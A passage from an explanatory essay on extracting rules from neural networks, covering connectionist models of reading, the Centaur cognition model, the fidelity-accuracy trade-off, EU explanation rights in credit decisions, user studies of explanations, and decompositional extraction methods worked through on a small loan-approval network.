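He is right that individual units are not theoretical entities like genes. The unit that mattered in PINT had a measurable effect, but its role emerged from training, and nobody had postulated it to explain anything about readers. He is less convincing when he concludes that, without the units, little remains except the claim that some network of a general kind may be involved, which is too weak to test. The claim about inconsistent neighbours was specific enough to test against Brown's account and could have failed that test.

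Green also shares Verleysen's worry that such a flexible network could fit almost anything. This objection is less serious here because Seidenberg and McClelland didn't fit the weights to the reading times. They did choose how to code letters and sounds, though, and they admit that the error scores depend on some arbitrary features of that coding.

*Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (Seidenberg, 1993) offers a different defence, based on a distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory summarises a set of experimental results and predicts more of the same kind. An explanatory theory derives the results from a few general principles that have support from elsewhere. In the reading model, for example, the effects of frequency and regularity both follow from how backpropagation changes weights, whereas a descriptive theory would list them as two separate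 facts.

The weakness of this defence is that general principles yield no predictions about reading until someone adds a training set and a way of coding letters and sounds. When the model failed on JINJE, researchers changed the coding and kept the principles. That may well have been the right decision, but if they respond to every failure this way, no experiment on reading can be evidence against the principles.

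Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green had been looking for the theory in the wrong place. Scientists put forward theories, use networks as tools for developing and testing them, and finally state them in words in an article. On this view, the modeller theorises with more abstract descriptions of how the network behaves, and units and weights were never meant to be the theoretical terms. Goldsmith's best example is a study by Plaut and Shallice of networks that imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words that look alike or have related meanings. Plaut and Shallice varied the architecture, the training procedure and other details, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. The errors depended instead on a property that all the versions shared: activity settled into stable patterns corresponding to the meanings of familiar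 words.

Green suggested that connectionists could defend their models by treating the units as literal neurons, but the models could then use only principles known to hold in the brain. Many would fail this test, since a typical unit excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, which few neurons in mammals do. Goldsmith sees no need to treat the units as neurons. A theory of the steps by which people read can be correct even if it doesn't say how neurons carry them out, just as a description of a program need not mention transistors.

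Goldsmith has the stronger argument, but it counts against the hope that a network will explain itself. If the modeller does the explaining, a network without a modeller's account explains nothing to a psychologist, however well it matches people. The modeller's account is also of limited use to the teacher. Plaut and Shallice could explain the pattern of errors because it persisted when details of the network changed, but the pronunciation of GEL may depend on those details.

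### Rules in behaviour and rules in the head

Rule extraction seems to conflict with connectionism, because many connectionists built networks to show that people do not need rules. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) models a well-known pattern in children, who often say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". Psychologists had explained "goed" by a newly learned rule for adding -ed. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network with 460 input units for the sound of a verb, 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, and no hidden units. They began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then started adding -ed to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and later recovered. It behaved as if it had learned a rule, although it had only weights adjusted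 during training on all the verbs.

Pinker and Prince objected in 1988 that the relapse came from a sudden increase in regular verbs, which the modellers had arranged and which children do not experience. This objection weakens the network as a model of children, but not the more general point that behaviour can fit a rule even when the system producing it stores no rule. *Quasiregularity and its discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) examines the legacy of this long argument.

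Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the whole programme of modelling human cognition with networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts consist of symbols that a person combines by rules, this is no surprise, because both thoughts use the same symbols and the same way of combining them. A network can learn to handle both sentences, but it could just as easily learn to handle only one, so being a network doesn't explain why people always have both abilities. Designers could build a network that must have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would then say that it merely implements a system of symbols, as circuits implement a program, and that the symbol system is what explains the abilities.

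Their argument is strong where human abilities are systematic, as they seem to be with simple sentences. It is weaker for reading aloud, because English spelling mixes patterns with exceptions, and readers' hesitations reflect that mixture.

Nobody has to settle this dispute before extracting a rule. Suppose a clerk decides loans by consulting a card with the lender's three rules on it. If someone crosses out the words "and has no guarantor", the clerk will start to refuse everyone with a debt. The clerk follows the rules, because the text on the card guides the decisions. The loan network contains no such text. To make the same change, an engineer would first have to discover that it requires setting the weight from e (a guarantor) to h2 at zero. Yet the original card and the original network lead to the same decisions, so one rule describes them both.

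An extracted rule is a claim about which outputs go with which inputs. A refused applicant can use it to work out that a guarantor would have changed the decision, which is true whether or not anything in the network resembles the rule. Anyone who also claims that a particular unit computes one of the rule's conditions has to examine that unit.

A claim about people needs yet more evidence. Suppose somebody extracted rules from the reading network, such as "words in -AVE rhyme with GAVE, except HAVE". Suppose the rules gave the same pronunciation as the network for 95% of words, and the network agreed with most readers on 97%. The rules would then match those readers on between 92% and 98% of words. The match would be 92% if the two sets of disagreements (5% and 3%) fell on different words, and 98% if the rules gave the readers' pronunciation wherever the network didn't. Even a perfect match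 would leave open whether readers have such rules in their heads. Evidence on that would have to come from people, such as how long they take to read inconsistent words.

### Centaur

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers now use connectionist techniques very widely, though few still call themselves connectionists. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) presents an ambitious recent example, Centaur. Centaur is a large language model rather than a simple feedforward classifier like the loan network. It is a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which had already learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice in a psychological experiment from a written description of the experiment and of what the participant has done so far.

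Binz and colleagues tuned the model on transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices. They left most of the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. In almost every experiment, Centaur was better at predicting the choices of participants who were not in its training data than the models psychologists had designed for the task. It also worked with altered cover stories and with some kinds of task that were missing from its training data.

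Unlike the reading network, which matched people's reading times without being trained on them, Centaur was trained directly on human choices, so Green's worry about flexible models applies to it more strongly. Its success with new participants and new tasks rules out simple memorisation, but it does not show that the model reaches its predictions by the steps that people use.

Two findings weaken the claim that Centaur captures human cognition in general, though neither makes its predictions less accurate on the experiments it was tuned for. Bowers and colleagues, who called Centaur a model without a theory, reported that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Liu and Ding replaced task descriptions with an instruction to always answer with the letter J. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions,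 and did so better than the specialised models. It had apparently picked up regularities in the sequences of answers that did not depend on understanding the task.

Binz and colleagues did obtain an explanation with Centaur's help, and their method supports Goldsmith. In one experiment, participants had to choose the better of two products from the ratings of several experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people first count the positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. Written as a formula, this hypothesis predicted the choices less well than Centaur did. The researchers then examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly. In many of these, people had sided with the more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that weighs the number of positive ratings and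 the experts' reliability together predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

The revised formula is a hypothesis about the participants, and it is short enough to read and dispute. It may not also explain Centaur's predictions, because two systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. To find out, someone would have to compare the formula's predictions with Centaur's choice by choice, including the choices Centaur got wrong.

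## Why extract rules from a network, and do they help the people who read them?

In 1988 Gallant built expert systems that used a neural network as their knowledge base. To explain the systems' inferences, he devised a routine that extracted rules from a simple network, and Zhou traces the field of rule extraction back to it. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle argued in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that networks might never realise their full potential without being able to explain their outputs. They gave several reasons for extracting rules, and a rule set that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

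### Five uses for a rule

The best-known reason for extracting rules is to help users accept the network. A loan officer who has to defend a refusal will trust a network more readily if the rules show her what its decisions depend on. Her trust is justified only if the rules are faithful to the network. If they merely sound sensible, she may defend decisions that the network made on different grounds.

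Safety-critical systems need faithful rules even more. Suppose engineers extract rules from a network that controls a drug pump, and find that none of the rules ever leads to an overdose. This is reassuring about the network only where the rules and the network agree. With 60 yes/no inputs, rules that match the network on all but one in a million combinations still leave more than a trillion combinations unchecked, and the overdose could be among them. (The engineers could also run the pump on the rules and discard the network, in which case only the rules would have to be safe.)

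Rules can also show where a network will generalise badly. Suppose a lender trained a network like our example on old files in which nobody had a guarantor. Backpropagation changes an input weight in proportion to the input, so the weight from e (a guarantor) would keep its small random starting value. If that value is close to zero, h2 fires for everybody with a debt, and the extracted rule is "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold and d does not". A loan officer reading this rule would notice that it omits guarantors before the network wrongly refused an applicant who had one. The rules must reproduce the network's faults for the officer to see this gap.

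The remaining two reasons concern the world more than the network. One is to discover regularities in data. If a network has picked up a pattern in who repays loans, extracting it as a rule can give an economist a hypothesis to test. The other is to pass knowledge to symbolic systems. Interviewing specialists and writing down their rules was slow, and a network trained on past cases might supply some of the rules instead. Ludermir (1998), in *Extracting Rules From Neural Networks*, concentrated on these two uses, data mining and the design of expert systems.

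Both of them need rules that describe borrowers correctly, whether or not the rules match the network. A rule that fits the repayment records but not the network is still useful to an economist.

### When the network is wrong

Zhou noticed that researchers were asking for both fidelity and accuracy without checking whether that was possible. In 2003, he and two colleagues had published an extraction algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with some settings, and high accuracy and moderate fidelity with others. He could not say which settings were better until he had decided what the rules were for.

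The loan network shows the difficulty. Suppose that applicants would repay exactly when they have at least two of the merits a, b and c, regardless of debts and guarantors. The network then wrongly refuses applicants who have at least two merits but also have a debt and no guarantor. These make up four of the 32 kinds of applicant, so its accuracy is 28/32. Three rules that we might extract from it compare as follows.

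| Approve if at least two of a, b and c hold... | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ...unless d holds without e | 32/32 | 28/32 |
| ...unless d holds without e and without c | 29/32 | 31/32 |
| (no exception) | 28/32 | 32/32 |

For any yes/no decision, rules can correct a network's errors only by disagreeing with it. Let p be the network's accuracy. On the share p of inputs where the network is right, the rules can match both the network and the truth. On the remaining share, 1 − p, they can match only one of the two. The rules' fidelity and accuracy therefore add up to at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is 1.875 in our example. If a network is right 90% of the time and the rules have a fidelity of 97%, the rules' accuracy cannot exceed 93%.

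Several groups had reported, usually as good news, that their rules were more accurate than the network they came from. Zhou pointed out that perfect fidelity to the network would have reduced the rules' accuracy to the network's level. Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Zhou's solution was to separate two tasks. Rule extraction *using* neural networks treats the network only as a tool for building an accurate and readable system, so researchers should judge the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and ignore fidelity. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand how a trained network works, so they should judge the rules by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, and ignore accuracy. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable in the second task, because they cannot show how the network works.

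The distinction is clearly right, and it sorts the reasons given in 1995 fairly well. Acceptance, safety checks and the search for weak spots call for extraction "for" the network, while discovery and expert systems call for extraction "using" it. But the applicant from our example, who has a job, some savings, a debt and no guarantor, needs both kinds of rule: the faithful one to learn why the lender refused her, and the accurate one to learn that the refusal was a mistake. Comparing the two rules shows that the clause about debt without a guarantor accounts for all of the network's errors.

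The lender might have trouble telling which rule is more accurate, because it has repayment records only for people it lent to. The rules with and without the exception agree on all 12 kinds of applicant that the network approves, so the lender could not learn from these records that the exception is wrong, however many years it collected them.

Zhou thought the field's main goal was to produce accurate and comprehensible systems, and that understanding a trained network was secondary. That ranking makes sense for a researcher choosing a method for a new problem, but less so once a company has put a network into service and the people it affects have a legal right to an explanation.

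### What must an explanation contain in law?

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, and a second court, in Vienna, then had to decide what else the company must tell her.

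The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check this information. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

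In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The company cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is complicated. The court said these requirements exist because people have to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

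The loan network's weights would therefore fail as an explanation, and so would the sums 9, 5 and 0 with their thresholds. The exact rule, "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold, unless d holds without e", would probably pass once a clerk had replaced the letters with words. It is short and describes the policy the lender actually applied.

The rule without the exception would fail, even if it predicted perfectly who repays. It implies that the lender should have approved the applicant, so, much like CK, she would have an explanation that contradicts the decision. The judgment thus requires fidelity, but it doesn't set a minimum percentage. An average would be the wrong thing to regulate, because rules with 95% fidelity give a false account of one decision in 20, and all of those decisions could be refusals.

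A company might satisfy the law without extracting any rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The company could work this out for the applicant by running the network five more times, reversing one answer each time.

| Changed answer | Decision |
|---|---|
| no steady job | refuse |
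| no savings | refuse |
| earlier loan repaid | refuse |
| no debt | approve |
| has a guarantor | approve |

She learns that she needs to clear the debt or find a guarantor, which may be all she wants. But the table wrongly suggests that her job and savings played no part in the lender's policy. If she found a guarantor and then lost her job, the lender would refuse her again, and she couldn't learn this from the five runs. The judges also required that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The rule meets this requirement better because it lists all five facts and shows how they combine.

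The lender might reasonably object that a good rule gives away its lending policy, since a competitor could copy the rule much more easily than it could make sense of a list of weights. The court held that a company with this objection must show the supposed trade secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access if that would compromise a trade secret. A lender who extracts an exact rule may therefore end up showing it to a regulator and giving the applicant only part of it.

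The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

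The GDPR right that CK relied on applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such restriction, so it could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who had consulted the network. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Extracted rules would meet half of this duty by supplying the main elements of the decision, provided the officer followed the network. They cannot show the network's role in the decision, which depends on how the lender works, such as whether officers may overrule the network and how often they do.

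Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but few people can use it yet. An amendment published in July 2026 did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems, including the provisions that classify credit scoring and the other uses on the same list as high-risk. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these uses. Until then, a lender could argue that its network does not count as high-risk.

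Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a further obstacle. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps its network unchanged therefore seems to be outside Article 86 indefinitely. For now, its customers have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

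### Can people use the rules they receive?

A rule can be faithful, short and lawful and still not help its reader. Studies of readers measure at least three effects. Readers understand a system if they can predict what it would do in a given case. They rely on it correctly if they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation merely persuades them if it makes them follow the advice more often, whether or not the advice is right.

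Explanations that only persuade people to follow advice more often can seem to have helped them judge when to follow it. Suppose a system gives yes/no advice on 100 loans and is right about 80. A loan officer who can't tell good advice from bad, and follows 70% of it, makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. Now suppose that explanations persuade her to follow 90% of the advice, although she still can't tell good from bad. She makes 74 correct decisions, 12 more than before, but she also accepts 18 of the 20 bad recommendations, up from 14. If the explanations had instead helped her to follow 90% of the good advice and only 30% of the bad, she would have made 86 correct decisions.

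The evidence for understanding is the most encouraging, though it does not particularly favour rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave about fifty students problems to solve using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules or oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of the inputs. They recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and most students found them the easiest to use. Larger models were harder to use.

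A decision table for the loan network would have four rows.

| Merits (job, savings, repaid loan) | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than two | any | any | refuse |
| two or three | no | any | approve |
| two or three | yes | yes | approve |
| two or three | yes | no | refuse |

This is the same policy as the M-of-N rule with its exception. With the table, a reader only has to find the right row, while the rule requires her to keep track of "at least" and "unless". Extracted rules can still be printed as a table, so the result is mainly a warning about how to present them. It also shows that counting rules and conditions is a limited measure of comprehensibility, since people can make more mistakes with one version of a policy than with another. The students did not have to decide whether to trust a system, so the study provides no evidence about reliance.

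Rules do better when compared with a list of how much each input contributed. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a single prediction by giving conditions that are almost always enough to produce the same output, whatever the other inputs are. For our applicant, the conditions would be a debt and no guarantor. In the paper's user study, people who saw such rules predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw a linear explanation or none. This is understanding in the sense above, because they had to apply the rules to cases they had not seen.

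*Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that measured understanding, persuasion and task performance. A few dozen participants received advice on insulin doses from a decision-support system for people with diabetes. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule that gave the deciding factor and the value at which the advice would have changed, and a third saw an example of a similar situation that had led to different advice. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, and the examples did not. But both kinds of explanation made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither helped them choose better doses than the group that saw no explanation.

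The study is small, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the doses, but its explanation of the result is plausible. Each rule covered a single decision and gave no medical reason for it, so a participant could learn which factor had decided the advice but not judge whether it should have. Clancey had the same problem with students who could read MYCIN's rule about tetracycline but not the reason for it.

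A rule that describes the whole system can also mislead people. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) deliberately built explanations that had high fidelity to a biased system but hid its bias, and found that they could lead domain experts to trust it. This can happen when two facts nearly always occur together. Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone born abroad, and nearly all such applicants in the test data live in one district. A rule that refuses people from that district will agree with the network on almost every test case, even though the network does not use addresses. High fidelity on a sample therefore does not prove that the rule uses the facts the network depends on. The lender could expose the substitution by changing only the country of birth in a few applications and running the network again.

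More elaborate explanations have not stopped people from relying too much on AI advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had people judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some participants could consult a dashboard of explanations, and others could ask for the same kinds of explanation in a conversation. Those who had the conversation understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups relied on it too much, and this overreliance increased when a large language model conducted the conversation. The participants saw several kinds of explanation, so we cannot attribute the result to rules in particular. But it suggests that better understanding does not automatically lead to better decisions.

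A faithful rule might not help readers judge when to rely on the network, because it shows only what the network does. To tell whether the network is wrong about an applicant, the loan officer needs other knowledge, such as that guarantors in her town rarely pay up or that the applicant cleared her debt last week. Rules are most likely to improve reliance when readers have such knowledge and the rule points them to the fact they should check. The participants in the insulin study had little knowledge of their own to compare with the system's advice. Experienced doctors might have benefited more from the same rules, but this needs testing.

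Some doubts about a network are hard to settle with any explanation. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, give as examples the concern that a biased dataset has produced a biased network and the suspicion that its outcomes are unfair. They also found a lack of methods suited to lay users. They considered rules arguably the most interpretable kind of explanation, but they based that judgement on the form of the rules. The experiments support only the claim that rules help people predict what a system will do, at least when the rules are short. Nobody has shown that rules reliably help people notice when the system is wrong.

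### How do researchers classify the methods?

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also proposed a five-part scheme for comparing extraction methods, which later surveys have largely followed. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define the parts as follows.

The expressive power of a method is the form of rule it produces. Besides propositional and M-of-N rules, methods can produce fuzzy rules, which use vague terms such as "income is high", and oblique rules. An oblique rule for the hidden unit h1 would be "if 4a + 4b + 4c + d > 7". This rule would be perfectly faithful to the unit but no easier to read, so extracting rules does not guarantee an explanation.

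Translucency is how much of the network's interior the method uses. Decompositional methods describe each hidden and output unit separately, then combine the descriptions. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and derive rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods use information from inside the network as a guide but produce rules that connect inputs directly to outputs. Zhou mentions a fourth group, compositional methods, which Tickle and others added in 1998, mainly for networks with loops.

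Portability is how widely a method can be used. Some methods work on any network, while others require a special training procedure or a change to the network's structure. A lender already using a network would need a method that works on any network, or would have to retrain its own, which might then decide some cases differently.

Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. The 2023 review adds completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. For example, the rule "approve if a and b hold and d does not" is true of the loan network but covers only four of the 32 possible applicants. The fifth part is the algorithm's complexity, meaning how quickly the work grows with the size of the network.

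The scheme describes well how a method works and how much computation it needs. It is weaker on the purposes its creators put forward, because it does not record who will read the rules or why. A method could score well on every part of the scheme even if nobody had tested its rules with readers.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues used an extended version of the scheme to survey the field. They searched the major academic databases and earlier surveys for English-language papers that presented a method for extracting rules from feedforward networks, described it clearly and tested it in experiments. They left out fuzzy rules, so their count understates the total. They found 89 papers, the earliest from 1988. Many appeared in the 1990s and fewer afterwards, but interest has recently revived. The papers contained 81 distinct methods, because some proposed several methods and some methods appeared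 in several papers. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

Of these, 78 describe the whole network and three explain individual decisions. The split is debatable, because the review counts Anchors among the 78, although it explains one prediction at a time. Still, few of the methods explain single decisions, which are what people such as CK want to know about. A rule for the whole network can answer them if it is exact, as it is for the loan network. If it is only approximate, it may be wrong about the person asking, and Ras and colleagues note that rules for one input and its neighbours are more faithful than rules for all possible inputs.

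## How are rules read from the units inside a network?

Decompositional methods start with single units, which are simple enough that we can often work out exactly which inputs switch them on. The methods write these conditions as rules, then substitute the rules for different units into each other until only the network's inputs and outputs remain.

The loan network suits this procedure because its units are always either on or off and each hidden unit stands for a named concept. Trained networks usually lack both properties, and researchers have spent more than thirty years trying to extract rules from networks without them.

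### Searching the inputs of one unit

The simplest method is a search that Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. It checks every set of inputs to a unit and keeps those that guarantee a sum above the threshold. The hidden unit h1 fires when 4a + 4b + 4c + d exceeds 7. Each of its four inputs can be in or out of a set, so there are 2⁴ = 16 sets to check.

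| Inputs in the set | Number of sets | Sum | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | off |
| d alone | 1 | 1 | off |
| one of a, b, c | 3 | 4 | off |
| one of a, b, c, with d | 3 | 5 | off |
| two of a, b, c | 3 | 8 | fires |
| two of a, b, c, with d | 3 | 9 | fires |
| a, b and c | 1 | 12 | fires |
| all four | 1 | 13 | fires |

Eight of the sets make h1 fire, but five of those contain a smaller set that also does. Removing those five leaves three rules: h1 fires if a and b hold, if a and c hold, or if b and c hold. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a breadth-first version of the search, which checks single inputs before larger sets. If it also skipped every set that contains a successful pair, it would find the same three rules after 10 checks (four single inputs and six pairs).

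Negative weights complicate the search. At h2, where 5d − 3e must exceed 4, a debt gives a sum of 5, but a guarantor would reduce it to 2, so a debt alone does not ensure that h2 fires. The search must therefore give every input that a rule leaves out the value that lowers the sum most, which leads to the rule "h2 fires if d holds and e does not". In the same way, it finds that the output unit fires if h1 does and h2 does not.

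The last step is substitution. Unit h1 can fire in three ways and h2 can stay off in two (no debt, or a guarantor), giving 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. These are the six ordinary rules given earlier for the loan network, such as "approve if a and b hold and d does not".

A unit with n yes/no inputs has 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Each hidden unit in Seidenberg and McClelland's reading network had 400 inputs, or about 10¹²⁰ sets. A faster search would not always help, because the list of rules can itself be too long. If a unit has 20 equal weights and fires when at least ten of its inputs are on, there are 184,756 sets of exactly ten, and each is a separate rule that can't be shortened.

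Researchers have therefore limited the search. If a rule may have at most three conditions, the unit with 400 inputs has only about 10.7 million sets, which a computer can check quickly. But the search misses every rule that needs more than three conditions. Another option is to check only the combinations that occur in the data.

The earliest methods belong to this family. MACIE, the program behind Gallant's expert systems, stored the network as a table of whole numbers that contained no if-then rules, but it justified its conclusions with such rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class both MACIE and Fu's KT algorithm, from the early 1990s, as subset searches. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, instead groups Gallant's method with those that probe the network from outside, because it tests combinations of input values against the network.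 The two descriptions are equivalent for a network without hidden units, since each unit's inputs are the network's inputs. The KT algorithm takes exponential time, and according to *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) it does not apply to deep networks, which have several hidden layers.

### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules SUBSET found often amounted to an M-of-N rule. For example, the three rules for h1 together require at least two of a, b and c. At the start of the 1990s they designed an algorithm that looks for M-of-N rules directly. It relies on their earlier procedure, KBANN, which builds a network from rules people already have.

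Suppose a lender's rulebook requires all three merits, a, b and c, for an applicant to count as creditworthy. KBANN would create a unit for "creditworthy", give it large equal weights from a, b and c, and set its threshold so that it fires only if all three hold. It would also add weak connections from other inputs, in case the rulebook had missed something. Before training, the network would make the same decisions as the rulebook. Training might then lower the threshold until two merits were enough, but the unit would still be labeled "creditworthy".

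After training, the algorithm simplifies each unit. Towell and Shavlik illustrate this on a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The weights from inputs A, C and F lie between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four lie between 1.0 and 1.2. The algorithm groups weights that are close together and replaces each with its group's average, here 6.1 or 1.1. It then removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires. If only one of A, C and F holds, all four small weights together bring the sum to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, below the threshold. If two hold, the sum is already 12.2 without the small weights. Removing the small weights leaves the rule "2 of A, C and F".

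The weight from d to h1 drops out for the same reason, which leaves the rule "at least 2 of a, b and c". The unit with 20 equal weights also gets a single rule, "at least 10 of 20", instead of 184,756 rules.

Often it is harder to tell whether a group matters, so the algorithm goes through the training examples and drops every group that makes no difference to any of them. This can make a rule less faithful than it appears. Suppose e (a guarantor) had got its weight of −3 at h2 from the rulebook, but nobody in the lender's files had a guarantor. The weight would make no difference to any example, so the algorithm would drop it, and the extracted rule would refuse everyone with a debt. The network would approve a debtor with two merits and a guarantor, but a test on the same files would show perfect fidelity because they contain no such applicant.

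The algorithm also has to retrain the thresholds while holding the weights fixed. This is because it treats every unit as completely on or off, but logistic units never fully reach either state.

### Two problems from molecular biology

Towell and Shavlik tested their method on two kinds of site in DNA, a chain of bases written A, C, G and T. A promoter is a stretch where a cell starts to copy a gene, and a splice junction is a boundary where the cell cuts a piece out of the copy. The existing rules correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples, which is no better than chance, and 61% of the splice-junction examples.

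They built networks from these rules, trained them and extracted new rules. To measure errors, they divided the examples into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, training on eight of the others and using the remaining one to decide when to stop. They repeated the whole procedure 11 times.

On test examples, the M-of-N rules did at least as well as the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik had to shorten the search for SUBSET's rules, which did significantly worse than the networks and the M-of-N rules on both tasks. For promoters, they also tested EITHER, a program that revises rules directly, without a network. It made slightly fewer errors than the M-of-N rules on the training examples but more on the test examples.

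Towell and Shavlik suspect that extraction removes some of what a network has memorised about its training examples. In earlier tests, the rules clearly outperformed the networks on both tasks. When they changed the training to reduce memorising, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant, which is decent evidence for their explanation. Alexander and Mozer, who also extracted rules unit by unit, mention evidence that symbolic descriptions generalise more robustly in fields that are inherently symbolic. DNA analysis seems to be such a field, so the result may not carry over to photographs or blood pressure.

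These are all measurements of accuracy. They show that the extracted rules recognised promoters well, but not how often they matched the network's answers. By Zhou's distinction, this was extraction *using* a network.

The promoter rules are also only partly readable. The original rules required an exact match at every listed position, whereas the extracted ones accept partial matches. For example, the first condition in one rule requires two of three particular bases. But half of the eight rules for the two main regions still add up weighted matches and compare the total with 10, so they are oblique rules. Towell and Shavlik call the result somewhat murky, though vastly easier to understand than the network's 3,000 connections. The trained network no longer used a large part of the original rules. EITHER discarded the same part, which suggests those rules were of little use for these data.

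The method assumes that training does not change what a unit stands for and that every trained unit's output is close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that both assumptions held. They add that networks with random starting weights violate these assumptions, which makes the method unsuitable for nearly every network a lender would already be using.

### Units that are only partly on

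Rule extraction can go wrong when units have intermediate values, as the loan network shows. With logistic units in place of step units, the network still makes the same 32 decisions. But suppose its output threshold were 4 instead of 3. An extraction method that treats units as on or off would find the same rule, because a fully active h1 contributes 5, more than the threshold. A logistic h1 is never fully active, so the actual sums are lower than those the method uses.

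| Applicant | h1 | h2 | Output sum (must exceed 4) | Network | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two merits, no debt, no guarantor | 0.73 | 0.02 | 3.57 | refuse | approve |
| two merits, debt, guarantor | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.81 | refuse | approve |
| three merits, no debt, no guarantor | 0.99 | 0.02 | 4.88 | approve | approve |

This network approves only applicants with all three merits, and it rejects even those if they have a debt but no guarantor. The extracted rule gives a different answer from the network for nine of the 32 kinds of applicant, so its fidelity is about 72%, even though the description of each unit looks correct on its own.

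One remedy is to make the units behave almost like steps. Al Iqbal's method, HERETIC, does this by multiplying the sum inside the logistic function by a constant greater than 100, which still leaves a slope for backpropagation to use. This works if the network is trained that way from the start. If a lender made the same change to the finished network above, it would approve nine kinds of applicant that it used to refuse. The extracted rule would then be faithful to the changed network but wouldn't explain the earlier refusals.

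### Following ranges through the whole network

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) describes validity interval analysis, a method that does not need units to be either on or off. It tries to prove a proposed rule by contradiction. The method gives every unit a range of possible activations, assumes that the rule's conditions hold but its conclusion is false, and checks whether the ranges can all hold at once.

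For the original network with logistic units and an output threshold of 3, the proposed rule "if an applicant has a debt and no guarantor, refuse" can be proved by contradiction. The conditions fix d at 1 and e at 0, while a, b and c may be anywhere from 0 to 1. The proof assumes the opposite of the conclusion, that the output sum exceeds 3. In the forward pass, the sum at h2 is 5, so h2 is 0.73. The sum at h1 lies between 1 and 13, so h1 is below 1. The output sum is therefore at most about 1.3, which contradicts the assumption. This proves that no applicant with a debt and no guarantor can be approved, without checking each applicant separately.

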